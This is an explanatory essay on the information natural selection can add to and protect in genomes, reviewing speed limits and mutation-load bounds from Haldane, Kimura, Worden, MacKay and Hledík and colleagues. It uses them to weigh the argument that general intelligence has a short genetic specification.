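# How much information natural selection can supply, and whether general intelligence is a complex adaptation

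## What does it mean to say that natural selection puts information into a genome?

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common over the generations when they help organisms survive and reproduce. Biologists mostly describe its results as traits, such as a thicker coat or a sharper eye. Since the early 1960s, some have also described selection as putting information into DNA, and have tried to work out how much it can put there and how fast. Their answers also matter to an argument about intelligence. If selection can supply only a modest amount of information, then whatever it did to give humans their general ability to solve problems must have a fairly short description, and a machine with a similar ability may be easier to build than the brain's complexity suggests.

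### Genomes and what changes them

An organism's genome is its complete set of DNA, a long chain molecule in which each position holds one of four chemical letters: A, C, G or T. The human genome has about three billion positions. Parents pass copies of their DNA to their offspring. Rare copying errors, called mutations, give a child a letter that neither parent had at that position. Most mutations do harm or make no difference, and a few help.

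If a new variant helps, its carriers leave more offspring on average and it tends to spread. This is selection, and biologists call an organism's expected number of offspring its fitness. Chance also affects which variants spread. A well-equipped animal can drown before it breeds, and in a small population such accidents can spread a useless variant to every member or eliminate a good one. Biologists call this random drift. In sexual species, recombination also shuffles the two parents' genes. It can bring together in one child two good variants that arose in different families, and it can separate a good variant from a harmful one beside it.

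### Counting in bits

A bit is the information gained when the number of possibilities halves. Finding the right door among sixteen takes four bits, because sixteen goes to eight, then four, then two, then one. A position in DNA has four possible letters, which two halvings reduce to one, so it can hold at most two bits. Three billion positions could therefore hold six billion bits, or 750 megabytes at eight bits to the byte.

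That figure measures capacity, which random DNA would fill just as completely. The relevant quantity is how much of the sequence is there because of selection. The population geneticist Motoo Kimura gave an early answer in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), which defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that the genome would occur by chance. On this definition, a stretch of DNA that chance would produce once in 1,024 tries holds ten bits.

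Kimura's definition works best when selection completely determines a sequence, which seldom happens. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) gives a more general definition, which can be explained with a thought experiment. Suppose a population evolves many times from the same conditions, and we record which genomes appear and how often. We then repeat the experiment without selection, so that mutation, drift and recombination continue but no genome gives its owner an advantage. The genetic information is the difference between the two sets of results.

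Suppose a genome has L positions, and selection allows only one particular letter at n of them and does not affect the rest. Without selection, all 4^L possible sequences are equally likely. With selection, only one in every 4^n of them ever appears. Cutting the possibilities by a factor of 4^n takes 2n halvings, so selection has put in 2n bits. The letters at the other L − n positions don't count, because a second run of evolution would put different letters there.

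The general formula is

D = Σ ψ(g) log₂ [ψ(g) / φ(g)]

where the sum runs over every possible genome g, ψ(g) is the probability of finding that genome when selection operates, and φ(g) is the probability of finding it when selection does not. In words: for each genome, ask how many times selection has doubled its chances, then average the answers, weighting each genome by how often it turns up under selection. Mathematicians know this quantity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when selection makes no difference, and in the example above the ratio is 4^n for every genome that still appears, which gives 2n again.

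The formula is useful when selection is weak. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 organisms with 1,000 positions, each with a better and a worse variant. Selection contributed only 0.088 bits per position, which corresponds to finding the better variant about two-thirds of the time instead of half the time. This effect would be hard to notice at a single position, but over the thousand positions it added up to 88 bits and moved the trait they jointly controlled far outside the range that chance would produce.

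The same comparison works for an organism's traits (its phenotype). We can compare how likely a given body or behaviour is with and without selection, and the result is again a number of bits. That number cannot exceed the figure for the genome, because selection can shape inherited traits only through the DNA that affects them. The argument about intelligence depends on this limit, since an inborn mental ability is a trait, and selection therefore cannot have put more information into it than into the genome.

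It is natural to say that this information is about the environment. Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, take the example of a bacterium that causes a disease like pneumonia. Its genome holds somewhat less than a million positions' worth of information in the human nose, but close to none almost anywhere else, because the bacterium would die there. They also watched information accumulate in a population of 3,600 self-copying computer programs, each 100 instructions long, that mutated and competed for room in a computer's memory. Nearly all the programs came to share the instructions that mattered for replication, while mutation scrambled the rest. The programs gained roughly six instructions' worth of information during one burst of adaptation lasting about 200 generations.

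Counting the functional sites in a real genome (positions where some changes would lower fitness) and assigning two bits to each can greatly overestimate the information that selection has supplied. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) shows this with an extreme case of epistasis, the dependence of one gene variant's effect on which other variants are present. In its model, a genome has five million positions, and every position interacts with every other. The population starts with a random sequence, and helpful mutations spread one at a time. After only about 17 of them the population is stuck, because any further single change would lower fitness. Every position is now a functional site, so the count gives ten million bits, although selection has changed only about one letter in 300,000. Roughly one sequence in fifteen million is a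 sticking point like this, so reaching one narrows the possibilities by about 24 bits.

Peck and Waxman also object to the definitions of Kimura and of Hledík's group, which compare organisms with one another without referring directly to the environment, and which can yield more bits than the number of possible genomes allows. The second objection is stronger against the version of the measure that tracks gene frequencies across a whole population than against the version for single genomes given above, which cannot exceed two bits per position as long as mutation favours no letter over another. Peck and Waxman propose ranking all possible types of organism by fitness and measuring how near the top the actual type comes, so that a type in the top thousandth scores about ten bits.

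Counting functional sites can overstate the information when epistasis is strong, and understate it when selection acts weakly on many positions that seem to have no function. This warning follows from both papers, and it matters more here than the choice between these measures.

### Adding information and keeping it

The speed limit is an upper bound on how much information selection can add to a population's genomes per generation. The complexity bound is a separate upper bound on how much genetic information selection can maintain against mutation.

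A genome is like a long text that survives only through hand copying. In every generation, copyists make several copies of each manuscript, with a few random slips, and then someone keeps the copies that work best and throws most of them away. The text is never edited in any other way. The speed limit arises because there are only so many copies to choose among, so each round can improve the text only so much, and all the possible improvements compete for the same round of choosing. The complexity bound applies even if the only aim is to stop the text from getting worse. A longer text collects more slips per copy, and past some length every copy has so many that discarding the worst no longer keeps up.

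The speed limit and the complexity bound are easy to confuse. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished them in the comments under his blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), after readers objected to it. He gave the example of a gene that duplicates by accident, after which the spare copy mutates and takes on a different job. The genome gains a long stretch of meaningful DNA with very little selection, so the speed limit hardly matters here. But selection must then protect every letter of the new gene from copying errors, so the whole gene counts toward the complexity bound.

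The limits also bear on different questions. The speed limit matters most for an ability that appeared recently, because selection had only a limited number of generations in which to add information, while the complexity bound is more relevant to the design of the whole organism, however old. A species at its complexity bound can keep evolving as new information replaces old, and Yudkowsky thinks animals have done this for most of their history. Hledík and colleagues proved a general bound on adding information, but they describe the amount that selection can maintain at a given cost as an open problem. Biologists' estimates of both limits vary enormously with their assumptions, above all about whether the species reproduces sexually.

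### Complex adaptations and general intelligence

We can't tell from a number of bits what kind of thing selection has built. The eye is biologists' standard example of an elaborate product of selection. The American evolutionary biologist George Williams used it in a 1966 book on adaptation, borrowing the description from the theologian William Paley. The eye has transparent lenses made of material unlike the rest of the body. A black membrane lies behind them at the only distance where a sharp image forms, and a large nerve runs from the membrane to the brain. Each part would be useless without the others. A complex adaptation is a trait made of many interdependent parts, each shaped by selection for what the whole does.

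Williams wanted biologists to use the idea sparingly. In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, he held that an effect deserves the name of function "only when chance can be ruled out as a possible explanation". Usefulness is not enough, because a useful effect may follow from physics alone or come along with an unrelated adaptation. In the second case it is a by-product, a trait that was not itself selected but exists because it comes with a selected trait. The redness of blood is an example of a by-product.

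There are limits to how intricate a by-product can be. Pinker and Bloom (1990), in *Natural language and natural selection*, argue that processes other than selection can account for simple or repetitive forms, such as chins and the hexagons of a honeycomb, but not for an eye, because working eyes make up a vanishingly small share of the possible arrangements of matter. This is close to Kimura's definition of information, in which a complex adaptation takes many bits because it is improbable. A by-product needs few or no bits beyond those that selection supplied for the trait it came with. Pinker and Bloom were writing about language, which the linguist Noam Chomsky and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had suggested might be a side effect of something else, such as a larger brain. They concluded that grammar has too many specialised parts to be a side effect.

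The same question arises for general intelligence, the capacity to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones our ancestors never met. People can learn calculus, chess and how to land aircraft, though no ancestor ever left more children by being good at any of these. Nearly all humans have general intelligence in this sense. It differs from the g factor, which describes differences between people and measures how far those who do well on one cognitive test also do well on others. If everyone in a population were a clone with identical scores, there would be no differences to correlate and so no g factor to measure, but they could all still learn chess.

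### From few bits to artificial intelligence

The argument starts from limits on how many bits selection can add per generation and how many it can protect from mutation. Everything selection contributed to the inborn design of the human brain has to fit within those limits, along with its contribution to the liver, the skin and the rest of the body. So general intelligence must have a fairly short genetic specification. Yudkowsky took the argument this far in a comment under the 2007 post, writing that the brain's core learning algorithms "must still in principle be specifiable in 25 megabytes", although a simulation that Yudkowsky had written to check the underlying calculation did not support it. The argument then moves from biology to engineering. If the specification is that short, human designers might find it, or find something else that does the same job, and artificial intelligence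 may be within their reach. Each step is open to doubt, because the limits may be much higher than the early estimates implied, and because a short specification can still be very hard to find, or of little use without the cells and the childhood that turn a genome into a mind.

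## How fast can natural selection add information?

The first estimates of the speed limit were based on deaths and failures to breed. In 1957 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane asked how many of these must occur before one gene variant can replace another throughout a species. A useful variant can spread only if its carriers' offspring take places that other organisms' offspring would have filled, and in a species that produces few young, few of these replacements can happen in each generation.

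### Deaths and bits

*Haldane's Dilemma* (Nelson, 2015) gives the example of a population of 1,000 organisms, each with one copy of every gene. One organism carries a new variant, and organisms with the old variant leave 1 per cent fewer offspring. Selection removes about ten organisms in the first generation, and this number falls slowly as the old variant becomes rare. By the time the new variant has taken over, selection has removed about 6,900 organisms, or 6.9 times the population.

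The total does not depend on how useful the variant is. Write p for the frequency of the new variant and s for the disadvantage of the old one. In each generation selection removes a fraction s(1 − p) of the population, and p rises by about s·p(1 − p). Dividing the deaths by the rise leaves 1/p, and adding that up from the starting frequency p₀ to 1 gives

total deaths ÷ population size = ln(1/p₀)

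The s cancels out because a more useful variant requires more deaths per generation, but for fewer generations. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9.

Mammals carry two copies of each gene, so an old version can partly hide the effect of a new one, and more deaths are then needed for the new version to replace the old. Haldane thought that most replacements in mammals would require between 10 and 100 times as many deaths as there are individuals in the population, and took 30 times as typical. If selection can remove 10 per cent of each generation, one replacement takes 30 ÷ 0.1 = 300 generations. By this accounting, two replacements take 600 generations even if they happen at the same time, because each needs its own deaths.

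Kimura turned the deaths into bits. Without selection, a variant carried by one organism in 1,000 has one chance in 1,000 of taking over, since every copy in the population is equally likely to be the one from which all later copies descend. If selection makes the takeover certain, then by Kimura's definition it has added log₂ 1,000 bits, or about ten. The deaths came to ln 1,000. The ratio between these two logarithms is the same for any starting frequency, and Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, gives the general result as

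H = Lₑ / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 Lₑ

where H is the number of bits gained per generation. Lₑ is the part of the genetic load that comes from replacing old variants with better ones. (Genetic load is the proportion by which a population's average fitness falls short of that of its fittest genotype.)

To estimate Lₑ, Kimura took Haldane's rate of one replacement every 300 generations and hypothesized that evolution tends to keep the total load as small as possible. This gave a load of 0.199 and an information gain of 0.29 bits per generation. Kimura estimated that animals had gained about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, since the beginning of the Cambrian period some 500 million years ago. The minimum-load hypothesis is speculative, so I don't put much weight on the 0.29 figure, but information is proportional to load even if the hypothesis is wrong.

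### Sixteen children and two survivors

A quicker calculation also gives a limit of this kind. Suppose every couple has 16 children and only two of them live to breed, so the population stays the same size. Narrowing 16 down to two takes three halvings, so selection can supply at most three bits per generation. With four children and two survivors, the limit is one bit, which *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gave as the most that a mammalian gene pool can acquire per generation. The actual gain would be smaller, because many deaths have nothing to do with genes.

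Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to a 1995 paper with the same main title, states the rule as a formula. If each couple has n children on average, the long-run gain is less than about log₂(n/2) bits per generation. Worden counts only information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. A species gains one bit when it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, or when the spread of its body weights narrows by half.

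The 1995 paper estimated that the total is typically a few bits per generation for the whole organism, and a small fraction of a bit for any one part, because selection on all the parts depends on the same limited number of deaths. The limit applies to long-run averages. For example, if a mole's genes still held switched-off instructions for eyes, its descendants could regain eyes within a few generations.

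Worden estimates that animals with brains have existed for about 100 million generations. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the nervous system, the design of any animal's brain could hold at most about ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Worden also concludes that humans can have very little brain design that other primates lack.

### MacKay's model

In 1999 the Cambridge physicist David MacKay circulated a paper that reached a very different answer for sexually reproducing species, and he repeated the result in a 2003 textbook on information theory. His model is simple enough to work through by hand.

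Give each organism a genome of G sites, and let each site be either good (1) or bad (0). Fitness is the number of good sites:

F = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_G

If every site starts out random, the average organism has G/2 good sites. Organisms differ, just as people who each toss a coin G times get different numbers of heads. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √G/2.

The organisms pair off and produce twice as many children as there were parents. Each child takes roughly half its sites from each parent. The children have the same average number of good sites as their parents, and the shuffling keeps the standard deviation at about √G/2. Then the half of the children with fewer good sites die. In a bell-shaped distribution, the average of the upper half is about 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average, so the survivors have on average about 0.4√G more good sites than their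 parents. They become the next parents, and the cycle repeats.

Without recombination, the same cull soon leaves little variation in fitness to select from. Removing the worse half narrows the variation, and because each child copies a single parent, only new mutations can widen it again. MacKay found that such a population gains at most about one bit per generation, which agrees with Kimura and Worden.

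Worden uses 10⁸ bits as a rough figure for the human genome. The square root of 10⁸ is 10,000, so the population would gain several thousand good sites per generation. The older limits allowed about one bit per generation.

The difference comes from how the two sides count deaths. Haldane counted a separate set of deaths for each replacement, but one death can remove many bad variants together. Nelson repeats an argument by George Williams that seems to rule out selection on many variants at once. Suppose that 10,000 useful variants are spreading, that the average animal lacks 1,000 of them, and that lacking each one reduces an animal's offspring by 1 per cent. An animal with the full set would have to leave over 23,000 times as many offspring as the average one, which no mammal could do.

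But no such animal would ever be born, since the chance of getting all 10,000 is less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰. Nearly all the animals in this population would lack between 940 and 1,060 of the variants, and one that lacked about 940 would be less than twice as fit as the average. Selection requires only these modest differences in fitness between animals that exist.

MacKay's starting conditions are harder to defend. The model begins with the good and bad versions of every site equally common, whereas two human genomes differ at only about one position in a thousand. With that little variation spread over 10⁸ sites, the standard deviation would be about 220 good sites instead of 5,000, and the same cull would gain about 180 good sites per generation. This rough calculation still assumes that half the children die purely because of their genes, but it suggests that the advantage of recombination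 doesn't depend on MacKay's starting conditions.

### Worden's reply

Worden's postscript makes two main objections to MacKay. One is that MacKay never properly defined the information. A genome of G sites with two possible settings each holds G bits of raw data however the sites are set, and only a privileged observer could tell which settings are "good".

I think this objection undermines the count for a single generation but not the count for the whole process. After the first cull, the average survivor is fitter than about four-fifths of random genomes. On Peck and Waxman's measure, which ranks all possible types by fitness, that is roughly two bits, even though the survivors have gained 4,000 good sites. But the next cull starts from a better population, and the survivors' genomes quickly become more improbable as the population moves further from the random average.

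When a fraction f of the G sites are good, the spread in the number of good sites is √(G·f(1 − f)), and each generation gains about 0.8 times that many. Going from half the sites good to all of them good therefore takes about 2√G generations, or 20,000 when G is 10⁸, if the population is large enough not to lose good variants by accident. Chance would produce the final genome once in 2^G tries, so selection has added 10⁸ bits by Kimura's definition, an average of about 5,000 bits per generation.

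The other objection is that fitness doesn't add up in this way. Worden describes MacKay's assumption as "throw in enough good ingredients to get a good result". A protein works only if it folds into the right shape, and the fold depends on its whole sequence. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all of its enzymes. An organ such as the eye or the brain needs many parts that fit together, and one wrong detail can ruin it.

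Part of this objection is less damaging than it sounds. If the effects of different genes multiply, their logarithms add, and the organism with more good sites is still fitter. Effects multiplied in the 1,000-position simulation by Hledík and colleagues, and information still accumulated across positions. The objection is more serious when one bad part reduces the whole product to zero, or when a change is good in one genome and bad in another. Both happen. In the extreme case that Peck and Waxman analysed, where every position interacts with every other, adaptation stops after a handful of changes. MacKay claimed only that fitness is roughly additive locally, meaning that a working organism has many possible small changes whose effects approximately add.

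Worden also argues that the fast rate is absurd, using the example of a new sense organ, such as an electric-field detector in a fish, that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 per cent. The chance of one fish having all 40 bits right by accident is about one in a trillion, so the organ must evolve in stages, say ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. One fish in 16 would have the right version of the first stage by chance. With a 2 per cent advantage, that version would take about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten successive stages would take 1,300 generations, which is 0.03 bits per generation. Worden says that, on MacKay's figures, the whole organ could have evolved in one generation.

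MacKay's model doesn't imply that. With 10⁸ sites, the good version of any one site becomes only about 0.004 percentage points more common in the first generation, and a particular set of 40 sites would take around 20,000 generations to become universal, much longer than Worden's 1,300. The model's total is large because a hundred million sites are all improving slowly at the same time. Worden's calculation gives a sensible rate for one organ whose parts must arrive in order, but it doesn't show that the fish's immune system and skin can't evolve while its electric sense is still evolving.

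### Interacting genes

How much the interactions matter is partly an empirical question. Barton (2017), in *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?*, studied it using the infinitesimal model, a standard description of traits that depend on so many variants that selection barely changes the frequency of any one. Biologists usually justify the model by assuming that the variants' effects add up, but Barton showed that it also applies when genes interact, provided that selection on each variant is weak compared with random drift.

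A variant whose effect depends on other genes still has an average effect across the combinations in which it occurs. If selection changes the frequency of each variant only slightly, the mix of combinations stays nearly the same, and so does the average. The population then responds much as it would if the effects were additive. Barton concludes that epistasis has "surprisingly little effect" on the response to selection, even when interactions account for much of the genetic variation and fitness has many separate peaks.

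Some evidence from plants supports this. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance* (2015), a study of the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus*, found that most genetic variation remained additive despite interactions between genes. For most traits, the interactions increased additive variation on average, which should speed up the response to selection, but they reduced it for particular combinations of gene frequencies.

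*Family-based selection* (2025) reports simulations in which interactions between pairs of sites slowed the response to selection under every breeding scheme, and stronger interactions slowed it more. After 100 generations, though, populations with and without these interactions had reached a similar level.

*The "New Synthesis"* (2022) describes a related rule from the geneticist Alan Robertson. Under the infinitesimal model, the total change selection can produce in a trait is the first generation's change multiplied by twice the effective population size. The effective size is the size of an idealised population that would show the same random change in gene frequencies as the real one. A breeding experiment with an effective size of 50 could move a trait about 100 times as far as in the first generation. The rule holds with epistasis and fits observations well.

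Worden is right that strictly additive fitness is unrealistic, but the assumption doesn't matter very much for traits that depend on many weakly selected variants. I'm less sure about a new organ with many essential parts, because Barton's argument needs weak selection on each variant, and a mutation that destroys the lens of an eye is strongly selected against. Barton thinks most of the variation in fitness may come from variants under strong selection, but that a substantial amount of adaptation may come from weakly selected ones.

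Even if MacKay's model is rejected, Worden's older limit fails in finite populations, as Hledík shows in an appendix to *Genetic information and biological optimization* (2024). Worden's measure goes up whenever a population becomes more uniform, and random drift makes populations more uniform without selection. A small island population with a mixture of blue and brown eyes will eventually have only one colour by chance, and on Worden's measure it has gained a bit of information. Hledík finds that the strict limit does hold if gene frequencies change without randomness and there is no recombination.

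### The general bound

Hledík, Barton and their colleague Gašper Tkačik proved a limit in 2022 that needs neither of those conditions and does not require fitness to be additive. It is

information gained per generation ≤ k N ⟨C⟩

N is the number of organisms in the population. The factor k is 1 for asexual species. It is 2 for sexual species in which selection affects the choice of both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures how much relative fitness varies in the population, and the angle brackets mean an average over the different courses that evolution might take. The information on the left compares evolution with and without selection, as before, but for the make-up of the whole population instead of a single genome. The information in genomes and traits can never exceed this population-level figure, so over any long period the limit covers them too. (The genome's figure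 can rise faster for a while.)

The exact definition of the cost is

C = Σ x_g ŵ_g log₂ ŵ_g

where x_g is the share of the population with genotype g, and ŵ_g is the relative fitness of that genotype, meaning its expected number of offspring divided by the population average. If everyone has the same fitness, every ŵ_g is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the cost is zero.

In the earlier example of couples with 16 children, if genes alone decide which two survive, an eighth of the children have a relative fitness of 8 and the rest have zero. The cost C is then ⅛ × 8 × log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the old answer of three bits per generation is the cost itself. Kimura's formula has the same meaning, because a small load L corresponds to a cost of at most about L/ln 2. In effect, the early limits capped the information a population can gain at C, and the general bound raises that cap to kN times C.

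The N comes from treating each of the N places in the next generation as a separate draw of a parent, or two draws if each child has two parents. Without selection, every organism would have the same chance in each draw. Selection gives fitter organisms a better chance, and C measures how far a single draw departs from equal chances. The sum of these departures over all N draws (or 2N) measures selection's total effect on what happened in that generation. Some of that effect leaves no trace in the population's later state, so the information that accumulates is usually less than the sum.

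How much is lost depends on the strength of selection. Hledík and colleagues follow one useful variant that starts as a single copy, with no further mutation. In a population of 100, it has a 1 per cent chance of taking over by luck. If selection is so strong that only the carrier reproduces, the variant takes over in one generation and selection adds log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. But the carrier has a relative fitness of 100 and the others have zero, so the cost is also 6.6. Selection therefore gains one bit per unit of cost, and the population size gives no advantage.

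Now suppose selection is weak and merely raises the chance of success from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. The information gained is

0.02 × log₂(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × log₂(0.98/0.99)

which comes to about 0.006 bits. That is a tiny amount, but the cost is much smaller still. As selection gets weaker, the gain approaches N bits per unit of cost, which here means 100.

Strong selection is wasteful because it mostly affects how a variant spreads rather than whether it does. It makes the variant spread quickly, in a way that drift would almost never produce, but the population ends up the same as if the variant had spread slowly. It also keeps favouring the variant after it has become common, when it would probably take over anyway. Hledík and colleagues calculated that selection that weakens as the variant becomes common can give it the same chance of taking over with considerably less selection overall.

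This explains why the early limits were so strict. Kimura's 1961 calculation and Worden's assumed that a good variant was certain to spread, which is the case with the highest cost, one unit per bit. If the calculation allows for chance, selection can make thousands of outcomes slightly more likely with the same number of deaths. Kimura came close to this in a paper published in 1995, which found a similar dependence on population size in a different setting.

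MacKay's result is also within the bound. Killing the worse half of the children amounts to one bit of selection, because the survivors have a relative fitness of 2. The limit is then one or two bits for each member of the population, so a gain of several thousand bits per generation needs a population of thousands. Although half the children die, selection on each site is very weak. With 10⁸ sites, a good version starts with an advantage of only about 0.016 per cent over the bad one.

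### Other ways to measure the speed

Mathematicians have derived other speed limits that also depend on variation in fitness. In *Information Geometry (Part 16)*, Baez (2017) shows that the square of the rate at which a population "learns" information equals the variance of its fitness. *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes* (2022) derives a limit on how quickly a measurable quantity can change, and separates the part due to selection from the part due to mutation.

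Both results concern the speed of change at a given moment, but the argument about intelligence depends on how much information has accumulated by the end. If a drought favours large beaks one year and rain favours small ones the next, average beak size keeps changing, but after ten years it may be back where it began.

An alternative limit on accumulation comes from an earlier theorem about fitness flux, which is the rate at which a population is climbing towards higher fitness. Hledík and colleagues write it as

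information gained per generation ≤ 2N⟨φ⟩

where φ is the fitness flux per generation. In their example the cost bound was tighter at first, when most of the selection was going into new adaptation. Later the population had adapted about as well as it could, and the flux fell to zero along with the gain in information. The cost of selection did not fall to zero, because selection still had to remove harmful mutations. The flux bound is thus better for a population near equilibrium, although its proof needs extra assumptions about how the population would behave without selection.

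### What the bound permits

Hledík and colleagues give an illustration with numbers roughly appropriate to humans. They take an effective population size of 10,000, set k to 2, and suppose that selection spends a cost of 0.03 on adding new information. This is a small cost, equivalent to removing the least fit 2 per cent of the population in each generation. The limit is

2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation

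Over a million generations, that makes 6 × 10⁸ bits, or 75 megabytes, a tenth of the human genome's maximum capacity. Kimura's rate of 0.29 bits per generation would give about 36 kilobytes in the same time.

They doubt that anything like this happened. Selection could add 600 bits per generation only if nearly all of it were weak, and some of it was probably strong and therefore less efficient. Its direction may also have changed at times, so that later generations undid earlier gains. And the 0.03 covers only new information, while any species must also use selection to protect the information it already has.

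The supply of mutations looks to me like an even more serious obstacle. When Hledík and colleagues added continuing mutation to their one-site example, information built up over roughly 1/μ generations, where μ is the chance of a mutation at that site per generation. In mammals μ is about 10⁻⁸, so 1/μ is 100 million generations. Useful mutations at a given site appear in the population much more often than that, but when selection is weak, most are lost by chance. In a million generations only about one letter in a hundred would be replaced, which leaves few changes from which weak selection could accumulate 600 million bits.

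## How much information can selection protect from mutation?

Mutation supplies the variants that selection spreads, but it much more often damages something that already works. If a genome has L functional sites and each has a chance μ of mutating per generation, every new copy picks up about μL harmful changes. In mammals μ is about 10⁻⁸, so a genome with 100 million functional sites would pick up about one per generation. Selection has to remove these changes as fast as they arise, or the genome decays. Since the 1930s biologists have used this requirement to estimate how many functional sites a species can maintain.

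### One mutation, one death

In a 1937 paper reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990), Haldane calculated how much harmful mutations reduce a species' reproduction. Suppose a mutation damages one in a million copies of a gene each generation. Animals have two copies of each gene, so two newborns in a million carry a new mutation. If the mutation kills every carrier, the species loses those two in a million. If it instead reduces each carrier's offspring by a thousandth, carriers build up until they make up two in every thousand of the population. The species then loses a thousandth of two in a thousand, which is again two in a million.

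In symbols, let x be the share of carriers and s the fraction by which the mutation lowers a carrier's fitness. Mutation adds new carriers at the rate 2μ and selection removes them at the rate xs, so the two balance when

xs = 2μ

The left-hand side is also the population's loss of fitness, so this loss depends on the mutation rate and not on how harmful the mutation is. Recessive mutations harm only organisms with two damaged copies, so each death removes two copies and the loss falls to μ. Using mutation rates from fruit flies, Haldane estimated the total loss over all genes at about 4 per cent for flies, and probably a little more for humans.

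The American geneticist Hermann Muller discussed the subject in a 1950 article, *Our load of mutations*, which gave genetic load its name. Biologists now summarise the result as "one mutation, one death", counting a failure to breed as a death.

The rule becomes a limit on genome size when mutations are numerous. Haldane showed that if each organism receives U new harmful mutations on average, an organism free of harmful mutations must leave about e^U times as many offspring as the average one. That is 2.7 times as many when U is 1, which most mammals could manage, and ten trillion times as many when U is 30. If U can't be much more than 1, the genome can't have many more than 1/μ functional sites.

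In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen reached a similar limit for the first self-copying molecules, which had no machinery for correcting errors. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, a 2008 paper, gives a short derivation. The chance that a copy of L letters contains no error is about e^(−μL). If every molecule makes two copies and only one of them can survive, perfect copies keep up their numbers only if at least half of all copies are perfect. That requires

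L < ln 2 / μ ≈ 0.69/μ

A molecule that miscopied one letter in 100 could therefore keep at most about 69 letters. Beyond this limit, called the error threshold, errors accumulate faster than selection can remove them, and the perfect sequence disappears.

There is some evidence that real genomes follow this pattern. Within broad groups of organisms, species with larger genomes tend to have lower mutation rates per site, so the number of mutations per genome stays roughly constant. Biologists call this Drake's rule. *Drake's rule as a consequence of approaching channel capacity* (Shadrin and Parkhomchuk, 2014) explains it by supposing that every species keeps about as much information as its mutation rate allows. But the paper's model is weak evidence about mammals because it leaves out recombination, which is the most important factor here.

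### The 25-megabyte calculation

Yudkowsky applied the rule to mammals in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. Suppose a couple has four children and two survive to breed, which is one bit of selection. One child then dies for each survivor, and if each death removes one mutation, selection can cope with about one new harmful mutation per child. At 10⁻⁸ errors per base, a child receives one harmful mutation when its genome has 10⁸ meaningful bases. Each base holds two bits, so the limit is about 2 × 10⁸ bits, or 25 megabytes.

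The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who at first objected to this argument, later found it much stronger and gave a toy version in the comments. In each round, we may correct one digit in a long binary string, and then one random digit flips. We can keep the string perfect for ever by correcting whichever digit flipped last. But if two random digits flip per round, errors build up until a quarter of the digits are wrong. At that point, random flips repair enough old errors that, together with our one correction, they offset the new ones. With ten flips per round, 45 per cent of the digits end up wrong, which is hardly better than chance.

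Aaronson noted that a genome with an error-correcting code could avoid the limit and be any length. Computers store data with such codes, which add extra digits that let the machine detect and repair damage. Cells do repair their DNA locally, but the figure of 10⁻⁸ covers only the errors that remain after those repairs, and nobody in the discussion knew of a code that protected a whole genome.

The calculation failed for a different reason. Yudkowsky checked it with a short program in which organisms mated at random, each pair had four children, and the better half of the children survived. With a mutation chance of 0.1 per site, the population should have kept about 10 good sites, but it kept about 20.

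The computer engineer Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster and tried it with 1,000 organisms, 1,000 sites and mutation rates (μ) from 0.03 to 0.14. The number of good sites the population could keep was proportional to 1/μ² instead of 1/μ, so halving the mutation rate roughly quadrupled that number. With a mutation rate of 0.005, the population kept about 947 of its 1,000 sites, although the original argument allowed only 200.

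Another commenter switched off sexual reproduction. The population then kept 6 sites at a mutation rate of 0.1, 12 or 13 at 0.05, and 27 at 0.025. These numbers are close to Eigen's limit of 0.69/μ. The limit was correct for asexual organisms, and the earlier runs had exceeded it because they included sexual reproduction.

Yudkowsky put a warning at the top of the post and withdrew the 25-megabyte figure, asking readers to cite only Williams's arguments and the Human Genome Project's count of fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes. He still held that selection has a speed limit and a complexity bound. He argued that species don't seem to gain thousands of bits per generation, and that there is no reason to think dogs are more complex than dinosaurs. Dai replied that helpful mutations may be too rare for such rapid gains, and that the comparison with dinosaurs has many possible explanations.

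A summary of the discussion on the community site LessWrong correctly points out that the failure of the calculation doesn't mean the human genome holds more than 25 megabytes. The argument had offered an upper limit, and without it the amount could be above 25 megabytes or well below.

### One death, many mutations

Even if every harmful mutation leads to one death on average, a single death can remove many mutations. In Dai's example, two parents each have 100 good genes and 100 bad ones. Because recombination shuffles their genes, two of their four children get 110 good and 90 bad, and the other two get 90 good and 110 bad. If the second pair dies, each survivor has ten fewer bad genes than either parent, after only two deaths.

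The same reasoning gives the 1/μ² rule. For simplicity, let each organism have one copy of the genome, and let M be the average number of harmful mutations it carries. If recombination scatters these mutations at random, the number varies between organisms with a standard deviation of about √M. When the half with more mutations dies, the survivors have about 0.8√M fewer than the average. Meanwhile mutation adds μL. The population is in balance when

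μL ≈ 0.8√M

M can grow with the genome, but only up to a point. If about half the sites are bad, the genome is no better than a random sequence. At the largest size that selection could maintain, M is therefore some fraction of L. Ignoring constants, we can replace M with L and get

μL ≈ √L, so L ≈ 1/μ²

For μ = 10⁻⁸ this is 10¹⁶ sites, about three million times the length of the human genome.

If all three billion positions in the human genome were functional, each new copy would pick up 30 harmful mutations. Then 0.8√M must equal 30, so M, the number of errors in the average organism, would be about 1,400. That is fewer than one error per two million positions, and the species could stay at that level indefinitely.

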